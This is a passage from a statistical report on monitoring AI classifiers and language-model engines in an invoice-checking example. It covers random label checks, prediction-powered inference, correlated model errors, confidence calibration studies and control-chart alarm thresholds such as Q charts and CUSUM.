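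The proposed method reproduces both kinds of change:

1. Take old cases with known answers.
2. Recreate the pipeline faults on them. If the customer's age is now missing for 60% of new cases, delete it from enough old cases to match.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only features that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known answers.

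In the subscription data with missing values, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 points for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. The improvement was smaller on 12 other datasets. For one measure of loan-default predictions with missing values, assuming no change came slightly closer than the method did.

Leest and colleagues introduced the faults in these tests themselves, and the method mostly had information about them. The method also assumes that the unaffected features still relate to the other features and the correct answers as before. In a 12-week illustration, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled within a week, and the researchers could not establish why.

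The method supports the claim that developers can handle restricted shifts, but it needs old cases with known answers and records of what the pipeline did. A company that has never checked a verdict can't start. It could ask its accountant to check a few hundred random invoices in the first week, which would also provide the reference set for average thresholded confidence and difference of confidences.

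### What 24 checks can show

If 100 of the 820 unanimous verdicts are wrong, the accountant has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error by checking 24 of the 820 at random. This takes two hours. Checking all 180 conflicts would take 15 hours and reveal none of the errors the engines share.

Finding an error is easier than measuring the error rate. If the accountant finds three errors among the 24 invoices, the estimate is 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of error rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 3% to 32%. Finding no errors wouldn't prove there are none. If only five of the 820 verdicts were wrong, an accountant who checked 24 would miss all five about 86% of the time.

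When a random sample contains no errors, the highest error rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of checks.

| Random checks without an error | Accountant's time | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 hours | 12% |
| 60 | 5 hours | 5% |
| 300 | 25 hours | 1% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of invoices. A company with 82,000 unanimous verdicts would still need about 24 checks to detect an error rate of 12%. More checks are needed when errors are rarer, so random checking is a poor defence against a mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases and causes great harm.

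### Combining labels with a proxy

Prediction-powered inference combines a few labels with a proxy score for every case. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a page in the documentation of a software library for evaluating AI systems, explains how to use it for monitoring. In its simplest form, the calculation is

estimate = mean proxy score on the unchecked cases + mean of (label − proxy score) on the checked cases

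Suppose the company wants to know how often the majority verdict is wrong. It asks another language model to flag every verdict it judges wrong. The accountant checks 200 of the 1,000 invoices at random and finds that the verdict was wrong on 11% of them, while the model flagged only 6%. On the other 800, the model flagged 5%. The estimated error rate is 5% + (11% − 6%), or 10%. The accountant's checks alone would give 11%, but the higher flag rate among the checked invoices suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more suspicious invoices than the rest.

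If the accountant picks the invoices at random, the correction removes the proxy's average error. A bad proxy therefore makes the estimate less precise without pushing it consistently up or down. Whether the method narrows the confidence interval depends on how closely the proxy follows the labels. GLIDE's version multiplies the proxy's contribution by a weight, where 1 gives the formula above and 0 uses the labels alone. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from labels alone multiplied by

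1 − ρ² × *N* / (*n* + *N*)

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and label, *n* is the number of checked cases and *N* the number of unchecked ones. The width of the interval changes with the square root of this factor.

With 40 checked cases, 120 unchecked ones and a correlation of 0.85, the interval is about 32% narrower, as if the accountant had checked 87 cases instead of 40. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only 3% narrower. With a weight of 1, a proxy that varies as much as the labels but is unrelated to them makes the interval about 53% wider. GLIDE calculates the weight from earlier batches and suggests 1 for the first, so a company with an untested proxy may do better to rely on labels alone in its first week.

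The method helps least with the errors that the other signals miss. For example, the company might use conflict between its engines as the proxy. With 100 shared errors, the majority is wrong only on invoices where all the engines agree, and the correlation between conflict and error is −0.16. Even the best weight would narrow the interval by less than 1%. The estimate would still be right on average, but only because of the accountant's labels.

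For continuous monitoring, the company repeats the calculation on each new batch and averages the results over all batches so far. It sets a maximum tolerable error rate in advance, and an alarm goes off when the lower confidence bound of the running average exceeds this limit. The company sets the bounds so that repeated testing doesn't cause too many false alarms. Because the labels are new, this system can detect concept shift, such as that caused by a tax rise, even when every engine's behaviour stays the same.

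GLIDE points out that a long stable period delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 15%, and the company tolerates 8%. The running average takes 22 weeks to pass 8%, but only five if the jump comes after ten stable weeks. The alarm comes even later, because it goes off only when the lower bound passes 8%. Averaging only the most recent batches shortens the delay.

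GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tests the method on 100 simulated batches, each with 160 cases and 40 labels. The true error rate was 30% for the first 25 batches and then rose by 12.5 to 22.5 percentage points, past a limit of 35%. Labels combined with the proxy detected the rise more often and sooner than labels alone. But the simulation favoured the proxy, which always rose with the true error rate and kept its correlation of 0.85. A real proxy might not react at all to a concept shift.

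### Which cases to check

*Targeted sampling* selects invoices with low confidence, conflicts or large payments for checking. If the signal works, this finds more errors per hour than random checks, but it misses the same errors the signal misses. The share of errors in such a sample is also a poor guide to the share in the remaining invoices.

With 60 checks and 100 shared errors, the company's options look like this:

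| Plan | Conflicts resolved | Shared errors found on average | Error rate it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 conflicts | 60 | 0 | Conflicts only |
| 60 of all invoices at random | 11 | 6 | All invoices |
| 60 unanimous invoices at random | 0 | 7 | Unanimous invoices only |
| 20 conflicts and 40 unanimous invoices, each at random | 20 | 5 | All invoices, after weighting |

The mixed plan is probably the best choice for a company that wants to resolve some conflicts and still notice shared errors. Suppose the checks show that the majority is right in all 20 conflicts and wrong on five of the 40 unanimous invoices (12.5%). Conflicts make up 18% of all invoices and unanimous verdicts 82%, so the majority's estimated error rate is 0.18 × 0% + 0.82 × 12.5%, or about 10%. Dividing the five errors by the 60 checks would give 8%, which is too low because conflicts make up a third of the checks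 but only 18% of all invoices.

The same correction works for other priorities, such as checking large payments more often, as long as every invoice has some chance of selection and the company records that chance.

### Who can supply the labels

Naveed and colleagues list delayed outcomes, expert review, user feedback, incident reports and business results as possible evidence. These differ in how soon they arrive and which cases they cover. An accountant can check an invoice today, but no expert can yet say whether a borrower will default. Solozobov puts the wait for loan outcomes at 12 to 36 months. Until then, the lender can check only part of what it wants to know, such as whether the model read an application correctly. User feedback may arrive sooner, but it's rarely a random sample. A supplier will complain if the company rejects a valid invoice but probably won't report an overpayment.

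Experts also make mistakes, which limits how small an error rate the company can measure. If the accountant misjudges 5% of verdicts in either direction, a system with no errors appears to have an error rate of 5%, and a true rate of 10% appears as 14%. The company could have two accountants judge some of the same invoices separately. Their disagreements would reveal some of these mistakes, but not those they share, such as both using the old tax rate. The accountants should also reach their verdicts before seeing the engines' verdicts, since a unanimous "valid" might influence them.

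A language model can judge far more cases than an accountant can, but Naveed and colleagues treat its scores as proxies for human judgement. They find little evidence about how reliable language models are as judges, and they recommend comparing the scores with human assessments across several models, prompts, subjects and periods.

### How well anyone has tested these signals in practice

The review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that developers shouldn't assume someone else has already validated a monitoring signal. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and 45 of those give no formal evaluation. Another 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Most of the 45 are monitoring tools' websites. Superwise, for example, reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows how much customers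 use its product but not how many errors it catches. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites.

Naveed and colleagues advise developers to test each proxy against sampled labels and report its false alarms and missed errors. The sample should include cases that the monitor did not flag. Developers should repeat the test when the system changes, because a proxy that worked before may stop working. When no feedback is available, the review recommends comparing several metrics. This can expose a faulty metric, but it can't distinguish between two situations that produce the same values on every metric.

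Checking unflagged cases matters most when a monitor looks successful. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 invoices. The accountant finds 12 errors in 30 flagged invoices and three in 60 unflagged ones, which are error rates of 40% and 5%. At those rates, there are 40 errors among the 100 flagged invoices and 45 among the 900 unflagged ones. By this estimate, the monitor misses more than half of all errors, even though flagged invoices are eight times as likely to be wrong.

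## How often engines are confidently wrong, and wrong together

A company that checks only invoices with low-confidence verdicts or conflicts between engines will miss most of its mistakes if confident errors and shared errors are common. Researchers have measured how common both are, though mostly on exam questions, because those have answer keys.

### One engine that repeats its mistakes

Kaihua Ding's audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether an engine that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put 394 questions to three OpenAI models (gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano). The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. The participants ran each question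 50 times per set-up and collected 265,000 answers.

Ding compared self-consistency over the 50 runs with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, so self-consistency gives some information about correctness, but not much.

The correlation was weakest for the largest model, gpt-4.1, on GPQA. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was wrong on 52% of all GPQA results, so a developer who kept only the high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by four percentage points. The smaller mini reached 80% agreement less often on the same questions, but only 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In a separate comparison, that share fell to 28% when mini reasoned step by step before answering.

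Ding's explanation is that self-consistency can't sort answers when nearly all of them score high on it. Post-training may also concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit didn't test this.

Running the engine again often would not have exposed the error. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, though they wrote their own prompts. The test may be at fault in some of these cases, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

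Part of the agreement also came from the order of the options. Ding reshuffled the options in 48 questions. Mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1's did on 56%. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained.

The 48% does not predict results for invoices, because GPQA is so hard that the models missed about half of it. High-agreement answers to routine questions should be right more often. The participants may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using recorded versions from April 2025. In that test, gpt-4.1 was again more consistent than mini but no more accurate, though the sample was too small to confirm that its confidence was less informative. The audit covers one model family from 2025 and no models trained to reason at length. It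 probably still holds for other models that the engine that repeats itself most may not be the most reliable.

Self-consistency did save computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer runs, with the same error rate.

### Confident errors in newer models

Ding ran a smaller test of three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten runs on each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet was also slightly more accurate than Opus overall, though the five-point gap amounts to only about two of the 48 questions.

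Studies of stated confidence have had mixed results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. In the condition with buried evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or more. Those ratings averaged 98, but only 81% of those answers were right. Four of the five lower-rated answers were wrong. A company that sent every answer rated below 90 to a person would have caught four errors and missed 22. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely, and they matched its accuracy more closely.

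High confidence in proofs was more trustworthy for some models than for others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that, at the highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was less than one percentage point for GPT-5.2, five points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1. For most models in the study, automatically accepting the most confident answers would have been unsafe. Claude Opus 4.5 had a fairly small calibration error although only 41% of its answers were right, so good calibration doesn't require high accuracy.

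Solving a problem first doesn't always make a model's confidence rating more accurate. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.34 before solving to 0.47 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Solving the problem often improved calibration elsewhere, so the effect depends on the task. Calibration errors were lower on factual questions than on logic questions.

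*ConfidenceBench* found that the larger model of each generation was better calibrated, which seems to contradict Ding. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where 0 is perfect and an engine that always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. The two findings may be compatible, because *ConfidenceBench* measured stated confidence and Ding measured repetition. A large model might state sensible percentages and still give the same wrong answer 50 times.

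### When the cases change and confidence stays high

These tests measure confidence at one point in time. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) tracked confidence as the data changed. They trained a simple text classifier to predict which messages people would forward most, using messages from January 2026 in eleven Telegram channels that report on war. When they ran it unchanged on messages from later months, its error rate rose from 13% to 35%. The error rate of a similar classifier, trained on climate posts from Reddit in 2019, rose from 15% to 35% by 2023.

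They also computed a label-free monitor for each period. The main text describes it as combining three signals: how easily another classifier can tell the new messages from the old ones, how stable the classifier's reasons for its predictions are, and how uncertain it is. The supplementary table describes only the last of these, averaged over each period, which amounts to average confidence with the scale reversed, so it's unclear how much the other two signals contributed.

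The rank correlation between the monitor and the true error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, but each series has only five periods. Two unrelated series of that length would reach 0.60 or more about 17% of the time, and 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. Rank correlation also ignores the size of changes, so it would be 1 if the monitor rose by one point every month while the error rate rose by 22 points in total. The monitor might show a developer that May was worse than January, but these results don't show that it can measure how much worse.

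Confidence did not fall as much as accuracy did. The accuracy of a version of the Telegram classifier trained on 2,400 messages fell from 84% in January to 65% in May, while the share of its answers that were confident but wrong rose from 2% to 9%. Answering only the 70% of inputs that the monitor rated safest lowered the error rate on Telegram from 29% to 23%.

An engine can stay just as confident when its data source becomes faulty. Shakhovska and colleagues combined a classifier that read Reddit posts with one that used data about their authors and communities, then corrupted the text. Weighting the two by their confidence gave an error rate of 45%, the same as simple averaging, because the classifier with corrupted text stayed confident. Reducing a classifier's weight when its inputs drifted from their earlier state cut the error rate to 31%. An invoice company could do the same if a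 scanner began to blur digits, but it would need stored inputs from before the fault.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The dispute over shared errors predates language models. Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the programs' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs.

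The programs were individually reliable, failing on fewer than one input in 1,000 on average. But the teams made related mistakes, even though they had worked separately. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. They defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs developed separately, the chance that both fail on a random input is

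joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is how often the engines would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so they fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose one invoice in ten is difficult, and each of three engines is wrong on 5% of ordinary invoices and 55% of difficult ones. Suppose also that the engines' mistakes on any particular invoice are independent.

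| | If all invoices were equally hard | With one difficult invoice in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each engine | 10% | 10% |
| Two given engines both wrong | 1% | 3.25% |
| Majority of three wrong | 2.8% | 6.4% |

On the difficult invoices, the majority is wrong 57% of the time, slightly more often than a single engine. Voting reduces errors only where each engine is usually right, and on these invoices each is usually wrong. A developer who assumed that the engines' errors were independent would also underestimate each engine's error rate, calculating 7.3% from the agreement rates in the second column when the true rate is 10%.

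### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in the answers of several hundred models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
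|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance level is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. It is probably too low on both, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If most people who don't know an answer would pick B, two unrelated models might too. The cause matters less to a company than the fact that the wrong answer gets two votes.

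Models from the same company, of similar size or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for these other factors. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A developer who picks engines from different companies might therefore still get two that make nearly the same errors.

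This measure doesn't work for the invoice company. When there are only two verdicts, two engines that are both wrong always agree, so the rate is 100% for any pair of engines. The company needs to know how often the engines are wrong together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that also works with two options. It's called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), and it compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

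CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In CAPA, the observed agreement on a question is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options. Two models that put 0.9 and 0.8 on "valid" would agree with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. The expected agreement uses the average probability each model gives to the correct answer and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. CAPA is 0 for independent models, 1 for models that always agree, and negative for models that agree less than independent models would.

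In the simplest case, the company uses only the verdicts. Engines A and B agree on 86% of its invoices. If they share no errors, they are right on 94% and 92%. Independent engines with those accuracies would agree on 87%, so CAPA is −0.07. If they share 100 errors, which is most of each engine's mistakes, they are right on only 84% and 82%, the expected agreement is 72%, and CAPA is 0.50. The company can't tell which CAPA value is right, because the expected agreement depends on the engines' accuracy, which it can't measure without labels.

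Goel and colleagues used labeled data to apply CAPA to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Similarity also matters when a company uses one language model to mark another's work. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues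 advise using correct answers to measure each judge's error on each model.

Both studies used models that are now old, but Ding found a similar pattern between gpt-4.1 and the newer Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Model compared with gpt-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
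| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance rates here allow for each model's preference for certain letters. The samples are tiny, and the result for Opus could be chance, but this is the most direct evidence that two models can confidently give the same wrong answer. On the questions where both models were wrong, gpt-4.1 gave its most common answer in 84% to 93% of runs on average, and the Claude models gave theirs in 70% to 87%. Checking for low confidence or for conflicts between the models would have missed many of those answers.

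### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The models couldn't search the internet. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 models reached 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote was wrong on about 14% of the questions even though at least one model had the right answer.

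When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm, because it may include questions that only one model missed, which would automatically count as full agreement.

Majority voting helped, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. A company with no labels doesn't know which engine is best, although public rankings might help it guess. Voting would have gained almost ten points over picking a model at random. The gain would have been much larger if the models' errors were independent, since 15 independent models with 75% accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

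The hardest questions help explain why so many models failed together. Some required the text of a resolution that the models had not received. Another was about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which the researchers think was too recent for the models' training data. Only one model answered it correctly. This resembles the case of the new tax rate, where adding engines may only add votes for the old law.

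The study also found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro more often than it did as Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison doesn't adjust for accuracy, so strong models look alike partly because they are right on the same questions. But it is another reason not to rely on buying engines from different companies.

### Choosing engines that fail differently

People who trust agreement can reply that these results only count against badly chosen engines, and that a company could choose engines for their different mistakes instead of their high accuracy. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) provides a theoretical basis for this by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs built by different methods. If what is difficult for one method is easy for another, two programs could fail together less often than they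 would if they failed independently.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and language models with different training histories. It also suggests treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning. For this to be practical, "new" must be defined narrowly. An accountant can't treat all 820 unanimous invoices as suspicious, but could check the first 20 from the Polish branch even if the engines agree on them. *Scaling Sameness* relies on the study by Kim and colleagues for evidence that engines can be wrong together, and doesn't report a test of its own recommendations.

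Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify models with different mistakes before anyone has labels. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much the answers helped to compress one another. A compression program shortens text by finding patterns in it. If two texts have similar patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. With *C* as the compressed length, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

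distance = (*C*(*x* and *y* together) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

If the texts take 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 together, the distance is (600 − 400) / 500, or 0.4. If they have no patterns in common and take 900 bytes together, the distance is 1.

The researchers then shuffled the bytes of each answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could explain. The remaining distance reflects the order of the text rather than which characters it contains. A larger distance went with slightly more shared failures before this correction and with fewer after it.

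Tieman and Markou compared the corrected distances with the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found an average rank correlation of −0.216 between distance and shared failure (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant.

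This partly supports the reply. A company that rents language models could calculate the distance on its first day, since the calculation requires only text. But a correlation of about −0.2 leaves most of the differences between pairs unexplained, and even the most distant pairs failed together more often than would be expected by chance. The study also covered only pairs, and Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing distant models would improve a vote. The method doesn't work for a rule checker or a classifier that returns only a verdict.

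An engine with a different source of information, such as a rule checker that looks up the current tax rate, seems more promising when the law changes. But if all the engines used the same table of tax rates, one wrong entry would create a new shared error.

The surest way to choose is to measure shared errors on a few labelled cases. Suppose the accountant has checked 60 unanimous invoices at random and found seven on which A, B and C were all wrong. The company can run any number of candidate engines on those seven without paying for another label. It might compare these two:

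- Engine D is right on 90% of invoices but repeats all seven shared errors.
- Engine E is right on only 88% but gets five of the seven right.

D scores higher on accuracy but would not help catch these errors. If E does equally well on the rest, it will conflict with the other three on about 71 of the 100 shared errors. It will also conflict with the majority on about 91 invoices where the majority is right and E is wrong. The accountant would therefore find an error in roughly 44% of E's conflicts, a much higher rate than in random checks. But this estimate is based on only seven cases. The 95% confidence interval for five out of seven is 29% to 96%, so the company should test E again as it collects more labels.

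A, B and C would still outvote E on all 71 of those invoices. Adding a different engine helps only if the company investigates cases where one engine disagrees with the rest.

### How plausible 100 shared errors are

Based on these studies, the invoice company's engines probably share some errors. Wherever researchers had an answer key, they found engines that were wrong together, usually more often than would happen by chance. An estimate that assumes the engines make errors independently is therefore probably optimistic.

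One hundred shared errors would make the majority wrong on 10% of invoices, a rate that would not be unusual on a hard test. The majority of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions about Colombian law, and all four models in Ding's comparison missed the same six of 46 GPQA questions (13%). Most invoices are probably easier than either test, so 10% may well be too high for an ordinary week, though it could be too low in the week after a tax change that is not reflected in any engine.

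The company can at least calculate how much its estimate depends on the similarity of its engines. Its three pairs disagree on 12% of invoices on average. If all three engines have the same error rate *e*, CAPA's definition gives

*e* × (1 − *e*) = 0.06 / (1 − CAPA)

If the majority is also right in every conflict, the number of wrong unanimous verdicts follows from *e*.

| Assumed CAPA | Error rate of each engine | Wrong unanimous verdicts out of 820 |
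|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 22 |
| 0.4 | 11.3% | 53 |
| 0.6 | 18.4% | 124 |

Every row has the same agreement rates. Independent engines would sometimes outvote a correct one, but the calculation rules this out, so the first row comes out at four instead of nearly zero.

Published figures can't show the company which row applies, because similarity varies with the engines and the task. Until the accountant has checked some of the unanimous invoices, a careful manager could report the whole range, from 6% to 18%. If the accountant checked 60 of them at random and found seven errors, the estimate would be about 96 wrong unanimous verdicts, which is between the last two rows. If the accountant found no errors, the last row would be very unlikely. The third row would be fairly unlikely too, because 60 random checks would miss all 53 errors among the 820 invoices only about 2%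 of the time.

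## Whether an alarm threshold can be set without past data

If the accountant's random checks find few errors, the company can let its engines run, but it still has to decide when to check again. In week one, 18% of invoices caused a conflict, and the company has to choose what rate in week two would be abnormal enough to prompt another check.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the general form of such a rule. The alarm goes off at the first time *t* when

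W(Z₁, …, Z*ₜ*) > *b*

The Z's are the values of the signal so far, W is a statistic computed from them, and *b* is the threshold. The developer chooses *b* so that false alarms are rare during a reference period when the system works normally, but a new system has had no such period.

In place of past data, the company can try using a requirement that it sets in advance, results from the first days of operation, or a stored set of invoices that it sends to the engines repeatedly. D3M used data held back from training, which a company that rents its engines usually doesn't have.

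### A requirement set in advance

The company can set an alarm threshold without past data by basing it on the accuracy it requires of each engine. At least one engine is wrong in every conflict, so three engines that are each right on at least 95% of invoices can conflict on at most 15% of them. In week one, the engines conflicted on 18% of invoices, which exceeds this limit. If the company requires only 90% accuracy, the limit is 30%.

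Staff time can also set a limit. At five minutes per conflict, an accountant with 20 hours a week can handle 240 conflicts, or 24% of the invoices.

Limits like these react slowly to change. Under the 30% limit, the conflict rate could jump from 18% to 28% overnight without an alarm. A conflict rate below the limit also doesn't show that the engines meet the requirement, because engines that make the same error don't conflict.

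### A baseline from the first weeks

To detect a jump like that, the company can compare each week with the weeks before it. If *p* is the baseline conflict rate, *m* the number of baseline invoices and *n* the number in the new week, a common rule puts the limits three standard errors from the baseline:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

If the rate is 18% in week one and each week has 1,000 invoices, the standard error of the difference between the two weeks is 1.7 percentage points. The rate in week two has to reach about 23% to cause an alarm, and a rise to 21% could easily be chance. With more baseline weeks, a smaller rise would cause an alarm, assuming the average stays at 18%.

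| Baseline | Alarm below | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| 4 weeks | 13.9% | 22.1% |
| 12 weeks | 14.2% | 21.8% |
| Unlimited | 14.4% | 21.6% |

Most of the gain from a longer baseline comes in the first month. After that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation within the new week, which a longer baseline can't reduce. A company with 4,000 invoices a week would get limits of 15.4% and 20.6% from a single baseline week.

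The formula treats invoices as independent of each other. If one supplier sends 50 invoices with an odd layout at once, conflicts come in clumps and the weekly rate varies more than the formula predicts. After a couple of months, the company can measure directly how much the rate varies from week to week and widen the limits if necessary.

A fall in the conflict rate also deserves attention. Suppose the provider of engine B replaces its model with the one behind engine A. A and B now always agree, so conflicts occur only when C disagrees with both, and the rate falls from 18% to 10%. The company is now comparing two models instead of three, even though the lower rate looks like an improvement.

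The conflict rate is an easy case because its expected spread can be calculated from the rate itself. Mean confidence has no such formula, so the company has to estimate both the mean and the spread from its own data. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated how much data this takes. When the mean and spread are known exactly, limits of three standard deviations give a false alarm about once in 370 values. When he estimated them from 100 single measurements, the average gap between false alarms rose to 574 values, but the standard deviation of the gaps was 1,218. Many gaps were short, and a few were extremely long. Limits that are too narrow by chance stay too narrow, so one false alarm makes others more likely.

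He recommended at least 300 measurements, or about 14 months of working days. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, a 2011 paper on the same problem, points out that a developer can't know how a chart with estimated limits actually performs, because that depends on the unknown true distribution.

### Charts that start almost at once

Statisticians designed self-starting control charts for short production runs and new processes. Douglas Hawkins proposed one in 1987, and Quesenberry published formulas for his version, the Q chart, in 1991. A self-starting chart compares each new value with the mean and spread of all the values before it, and allows for how few there are. For the *r*th value, *x*ᵣ,

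Qᵣ = Φ⁻¹(G(√((*r* − 1)/*r*) × (*x*ᵣ − mean of earlier values) / standard deviation of earlier values))

G is the cumulative distribution function of Student's *t* distribution with *r* − 2 degrees of freedom, which allows for a poorly known spread. Φ⁻¹ converts the result into the matching standard normal value. The chart can start with the third value. If the process is stable and its values follow a normal distribution, the Q values are independent and standard normal, so the developer knows in advance how often they will exceed any given limit.

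Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a day and the conflict rates on the first five days are 17%, 19%, 18%, 20% and 16%. On day six the rate is 24%, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean of the first five days. Q is only 2.2, because five similar values are weak evidence that the spread is so small.

The rate then stays at 24%, but Q falls to 1.4 on day seven and 1.1 on day eight because the new values raise the running mean and the spread. A limit of three would miss this change. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, found that the usual test for a single point beyond three standard deviations generally has poor sensitivity. He also studied charts that accumulate evidence over several values.

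The best-known chart of this kind is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Its update rule is

S*ₜ* = max(0, S*ₜ*₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), with S₀ = 0

Here *z*ₜ is the distance of the new value from the baseline in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance that makes the sum shrink when deviations are small. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold *h*. A second sum, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects falls. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the upward sum gives a false alarm about once in 340 values when the process is stable. The company can use Q in place of *z*, and the chart then needs no separate baseline.

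| Day | Conflict rate | Q | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16% | −1.34 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 24% | 2.23 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 24% | 1.40 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 24% | 1.13 | 3.26 |
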